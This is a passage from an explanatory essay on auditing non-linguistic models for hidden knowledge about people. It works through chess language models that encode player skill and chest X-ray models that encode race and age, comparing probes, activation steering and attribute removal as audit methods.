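Cruz's data can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the moves he probed for came from the known best line and not from the network's later choices. An auditor could start with positions in which the network goes wrong, let it play on, record its third move, and check whether its earlier activations predicted that move or the best one. If they predicted its mistakes, they would carry information about this network in particular. But the network might only have misjudged the position in the same way both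 times, and so represented a bad move as the best one.

A stronger test would change who makes the later moves. The auditor could fine-tune copies of the network to play in teams, with a signal indicating whether the network itself or a beginner will make the third move. When a beginner will make it, the network should avoid brilliant first moves that need a difficult follow-up. If it also adjusted to its own particular weaknesses when it would make the third move itself, but ignored them when an equally strong partner would, it would be distinguishing its own future play from that of others. The fine-tuning might have taught it this, so the auditor would also need to compare how quickly the copies learned about themselves and about unfamiliar partners. Without such a result, look-ahead is evidence that a network knows a great deal about chess, and an auditor shouldn't count it as self-knowledge.

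## Two worked audits for hidden knowledge of humans

Researchers have already carried out large parts of a real audit on both chess and X-ray models, which have so far served mainly as invented examples. For each model, an auditor needs to know whether the inputs contain information about people, which readers can decode it, whether the model uses it, and whether the model could put it into words.

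### A chess model that read only moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, one with 8 layers and one with 16, on 16 million games played by people on the chess website Lichess. Each model read games as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. The models therefore learned from human play, including its mistakes, whereas AlphaZero learned from games against itself. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting.

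The strings contained no ratings, but the moves carry information about them. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating advantage of 500 points gives an expected score of about 0.95 per game. Players that far apart choose noticeably different moves, so a reader with enough games could learn to tell them apart.

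Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The difference looks modest partly because most games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even always guessing the middle of that range would rarely be far off.

He then gave the probe the clearer task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on a random network of the same size. For the 8-layer model, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. Training the 16-layer model cut the probe's errors by about two-thirds, from 30.7% to 9.5%.

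Karvonen did not test whether the activations contain more information about a player than a simple count of blunders does. The probe therefore shows that skill can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model represents the player in any more detail.

### Changing the skill direction

To test whether the model used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction v in the space of activations. He then changed each activation x to

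x′ = x + αv,

with a positive α to represent stronger play and a negative α to represent weaker play. Each altered model played 5,000 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position and another 5,000 that began after 20 random moves. The table gives the model's score, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Model and start | Unaltered | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
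| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random moves first | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random moves first | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The low scores in the last column are weak evidence by themselves, because many large disturbances would make a chess model play worse even if it still made legal moves. These models made legal moves more than 98% of the time. The improvements are much harder to attribute to damage. Karvonen reported the best of several settings, so the gain from 69.6% to 72.3% may be partly luck, but luck could not plausibly explain a rise from 16.7% to 43.2%.

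He thinks the model predicts the moves that the players in a given game would make. After 20 random moves, the game looks like one between weak players, so the model continues with weak moves. Adding the skill direction restores some of the ability the model already had. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill.

But no weak player made those random moves, so the probe's response to them suggests that the direction may track the quality of the moves so far rather than a belief about who made them. In Dienes and Perner's terms, the model may represent beginner's play without attributing it to a player. Games between a beginner and a master could help decide this, but Karvonen did not report such a test.

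Even on the more cautious reading, a model trained only on chess moves learned a variable that tracks a human trait, and changing that variable more than doubled the model's score in one setting. A developer who assumed that chess records contain nothing about people would have missed something that affects the model's behaviour.

An auditor could not have learned any of this by asking the model questions, because its vocabulary is the 32 characters used to write down games. It could spell "bad", but nothing in its training connects that word with a player. An auditor who ran only the rating regression would have learned more, but might have dismissed a 65-point advantage as too small to matter.

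The choice of layer could also have misled her. In a related experiment, Karvonen removed a piece from the 8-layer model's internal representation of the board and checked whether the model's moves were legal without that piece. They were legal 7.7% of the time when he changed only the first layer and 85.5% of the time when he changed only the fifth.

### Maia-2, where the answer is known in advance

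The chess model Maia-2 can serve as a positive control, a case in which a sound search must succeed. Its developers trained it to predict people's moves from the position and both players' ratings, so it has knowledge of human players by design rather than through a leak.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside Maia-2 when the rating changes but the board and weights stay fixed. They gave both players the same rating and tried 11 rating bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and switches to the best move at some higher one. At low ratings, the model might fail to represent the threats on the board, or it might represent them and not act on them.

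To find out which, they trained linear probes to detect 172 facts that a program can calculate from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces. The probes were right about 96% of the time at every rating. A typical probe's accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between ratings, and probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate when tested at the lowest. When Maia-2 predicts a novice's blunder, its activations still contain the information that a stronger player would act on.

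Maia-2's design makes this stability less surprising. The rating enters only after an earlier part of the network has processed the board, and it affects how the later layers combine the results. The probes would lose the board information only if those layers erased it. All 172 facts concern the current position, so the result doesn't cover planning of the kind Cruz found in Leela Chess Zero.

Jiao and colleagues next retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move. They trained a separate one for each of 71 concepts. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Output layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%.

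A new output layer is a kind of probe, so these figures measure what an outsider can recover from the activations, not what Maia-2 was doing before the layer was added. The figures may also overstate how well the method works. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each layer on positions in which the best move dealt with its concept, so a layer for undefended pieces on the square e5 could do well just by favouring captures on e5. On positions that involved other concepts, the new layers mostly did worse than the original.

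In another intervention, Jiao and colleagues left Maia-2's weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Amplifying the features associated with a concept raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified randomly chosen features. The concept information can therefore influence Maia-2's choice of move at low ratings, at least when it is amplified.

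The probes in this study test for knowledge of chess, but Maia-2's knowledge of people lies in how it uses a player's rating, for example to predict which threats a 1100-rated player will miss. An auditor who ran only one of the probes would see nearly the same accuracy at every rating and might conclude that the rating makes no difference. But on the same kind of position, the share of best moves rises from 14.4% in the lowest band to 89.4% for ratings of 1800 to 1999. An auditor who changed the rating while keeping the board fixed would find this knowledge immediately.

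That test is easy only because Maia-2 has a labelled input for ratings. Karvonen's models had no such input, so an auditor had to find the skill direction first. A search that fails on Maia-2 is too weak, but one that succeeds may still miss what a model has learned without a labelled input. Karvonen's 16-layer model would be a harder and more realistic control.

Maia-2 also shows that performance can understate a model's knowledge. At low ratings it plays as if it misses forks, although a probe can detect them from its activations. A model trained on weak players' games might likewise encode more about chess, or about the players, than its moves suggest.

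### Reading race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks that could predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The paper treats race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

The networks could identify patients' race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues measured how well they did this by the AUC, the probability that a network gives a random member of a group a higher score for that group than it gives a random non-member. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For Black patients, the AUC was at least 0.98 on three collections of chest X-rays, and between 0.96 and 0.98 when a network was tested on a collection it had not trained on. It was 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

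They then ruled out the obvious explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Bone density differs somewhat between groups, but when they clipped the brightest parts of the images to hide it, the AUC for predicting race was still at least 0.94.

Damaging the images didn't isolate the signal either. The networks usually performed almost as well on one ninth of an image as on the whole. After a filter removed the coarse structure, the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the images as X-rays, yet the networks still performed well. Their performance fell at very low resolution but stayed above chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels.

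Later work has found part of the answer. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Burns and colleagues could identify race from the distribution of grey levels alone, without information about where anything was in the image. Lotter found that technical settings, such as the angle of the view, contribute a great deal. Some of the information may therefore come from how hospitals take pictures of different patients rather than from the patients' bodies. An auditor should still count it as information about people, because a model could use it to treat groups differently.

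The finding doesn't hold equally for every kind of data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, predicted sex almost perfectly and age well, but reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on X-rays from one institution. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way the earlier study reused networks from other datasets may have weakened its result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but race poorly. The race predictions generalized poorly between institutions and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, showed that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the problem isn't limited to images.

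This step of the audit depends more than any other on who or what reads the X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. A linear probe on a frozen X-ray model outperformed them. An auditor who had only asked experts whether X-rays reveal race would probably have been told that they don't, and would not have searched any further.

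### Whether disease detectors use race

Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to recognise race, so the results show only that the images contain that information. It would be more worrying if a network trained to detect disease also learned to recognise race. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had already found that disease-detection networks were more likely to classify sick patients as healthy if the patients belonged to under-served groups. If those networks could recognise race, that might explain the bias.

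In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the race study, the researchers directly tested a disease detector for knowledge of race. They froze the trained detector, replaced its last layer, and trained the new layer to predict race from the remaining activations. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86, which they took as a sign that the detector had implicitly learned to recognise race.

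Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test with the baselines it needed. They trained the same kind of new last layer on four frozen networks, with these AUCs on one collection of chest X-rays:

| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
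| Disease detection, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Recognising objects in ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network in the third row was never trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to extract race from them. Yet the new layer predicted race as well from that network's features as from the disease detector's. So the 0.78 in the first row is not evidence that training on disease taught the detector anything about race.

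Glocker and colleagues illustrate the mistake with coloured shapes. Suppose a network uses two measurements to sort items by colour, and those measurements, weighted differently, also determine shape. A new last layer could then predict the shape perfectly, even though the network doesn't use shape to sort the items.

They also looked for other signs that a network was using race to detect disease. A network trained on disease, sex and race together detected disease about as well as one trained on disease alone, so explicit information about race did not seem to help with diagnosis. In the disease-only network, the main directions of variation separated sick patients from healthy ones but showed no obvious separation by race.

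Some of the apparent unfairness came from the test data. With the same threshold for all patients, the network wrongly assigned "no finding" to 23% of scans with a finding from Black patients, compared with a target of 20%. This excess disappeared when Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set to match the groups in age and rates of disease. But even after resampling, the network caught 72% of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 78% in White patients.

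They found no strong evidence that the detectors used race, but acknowledged that their methods could miss weak effects. None of the methods changed the race information inside a trained detector to see whether its diagnosis changed, which would have tested more directly whether the detector used race. The result may also depend on the kind of model. Their follow-up, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), examined a foundation model, a large general network that developers adapt to many tasks. According to Sutariya and Petersen, racial groups differed more in its activations than in those of a single-disease detector.

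Other researchers connect encoding with unfairness more closely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found demographic information in disease models for chest X-rays, skin and eyes, and argue that it leads to unequal performance. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring how the strength of the encoding correlates with unfairness. Such a correlation is better evidence than a single probe score, but it can't show by itself that race information causes the errors, because a third factor, such as the mix of patients in the training data, could increase both the encoding and the unfairness.

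### Taking the attribute out

Two studies from 2026 come closer to testing use, by removing an attribute from a model's activations and measuring what happens to its diagnoses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 attributes on about 230,000 chest X-rays. For an attribute a, they found the part of the activations X that a linear rule can predict from a, and subtracted it:

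X̃ = X − X̂(a).

They trained one disease classifier on X and another on X̃. The drop in AUC measures how much the classifier depended on the attribute. Averaged over six models and ten findings, the results looked like this:

| Attribute | How well a linear probe reads it (AUC) | Drop in diagnostic AUC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
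| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

A probe's accuracy in reading an attribute was a poor predictor of how much the classifier depended on that attribute. The attribute's association with the disease in the hospital's records was a much better predictor and explained about half of the variation in the drops. Heart failure often comes with signs that radiologists look for on a chest X-ray, while sex has little to do with most of these signs.

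Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, which could have compensated by using other information that correlates with race. The drop for race therefore measures how much a classifier needs race, and an existing classifier might use it without needing it. They also removed only the linear part of the race information, so a multilayer probe could still predict race from the altered activations with an AUC of 0.91. When they tried a nonlinear removal, sex and race again had the smallest effects of the five attributes tested.

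The AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks patients. If a classifier gave every patient in one group a slightly lower score for disease, the ranking within that group would stay the same and the overall AUC might hardly change. But at a fixed threshold, more sick patients in that group would be sent home.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured errors at a fixed threshold. They removed the linear information about sex, race and age together and then trained new classifiers. In one model, patients under 40 had been 16.7 percentage points more likely than the largest age group to receive a false "no finding". After the removal, the gap was 5.4 points. In another model, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points.

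Age information therefore probably affected who received a wrong diagnosis, although the joint removal makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to age. Kim and colleagues had found that removing age together with two heart conditions did not narrow the gaps in AUC between age groups. The two results are compatible if age mostly shifts all of a group's scores up or down together, which changes the errors at a threshold but not the ranking within the group.

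The evidence on race is inconclusive. In the first model, the gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true change could have been zero. In the second model, the gap barely changed (10.6 to 9.6). The small drop Kim and colleagues measured doesn't rule out such an effect either.

Askari and Golnari's results also show that a single weak probe can badly mislead an auditor. Before the removal, a linear probe predicted patients' sex from the second model with an AUC of 0.998. Afterwards, the linear probe reached only 0.683, but a probe with one hidden layer still reached 0.994. An auditor who used only the linear probe might have reported that most of the information was gone.

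Developers can take steps before training that make an attribute harder to read from a model. Sutariya and Petersen trained a disease detector with several precautions against bias, and a new last layer predicted race from the detector's features with an AUC of only 0.64. Cropping the images to the lungs made no difference on data from the same source. On data from another hospital, cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. These figures aren't directly comparable with Glocker's 0.78, because the studies used different patients, racial categories and amounts of data.

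A model can also hold knowledge of particular people. Askari and Golnari tested whether a classifier's outputs revealed that a given patient's records had been in its training data. For one X-ray model, the AUC for this test was 0.694 with a linear classifier and 0.907 with a larger one that diagnosed disease no better. How clearly the model encoded a patient's sex, race or age was almost unrelated to how exposed that patient was. An audit limited to demographic attributes would therefore have missed this knowledge.

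### The verdicts

| | Karvonen's chess model: players' skill | Maia-2: players' skill | Disease classifiers: race | Disease classifiers: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the inputs? | Yes, in the moves | Yes, as a labelled input | Yes, in a form that researchers only partly understand | Yes |
| Decodable, and by which reader? | Yes, by a linear probe | Yes, directly from the input | Yes, by linear probes, but not reliably by radiologists | Yes, by linear probes |
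| Used? | Yes, at least as quality of play | Yes, by design | Not shown, and not ruled out | Probably |
| Sayable? | No | No | No | No |
| Verdict from questions alone | No sign of the knowledge | No sign of the knowledge | No sign of the knowledge | No sign of the knowledge |
| Verdict from one weak probe | A small effect of doubtful importance | Rating makes no difference to the model | The detector has learned race and may be using it | After linear removal, the information has gone |

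The age entry in the last row comes from Askari and Golnari's second model. After the removal, a linear probe for age scored 0.511, about chance, while the probe with a hidden layer still scored 0.692.

Asking questions reveals nothing in any of the four columns, although both chess models depend heavily on what they register about players and the disease classifiers probably depend on age. A model that can't use language can still hold important knowledge about people, and the auditor has to look for it in the model's behavior and in what changes when she intervenes.

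Probes can err in the opposite direction, because the model may not use an attribute that a probe can decode. An auditor who ranked Kim and colleagues' attributes by how well a probe could read them would have put sex at the top and heart failure well below it. But removing sex barely changed the diagnoses, while removing heart failure changed them more than removing any other attribute did.
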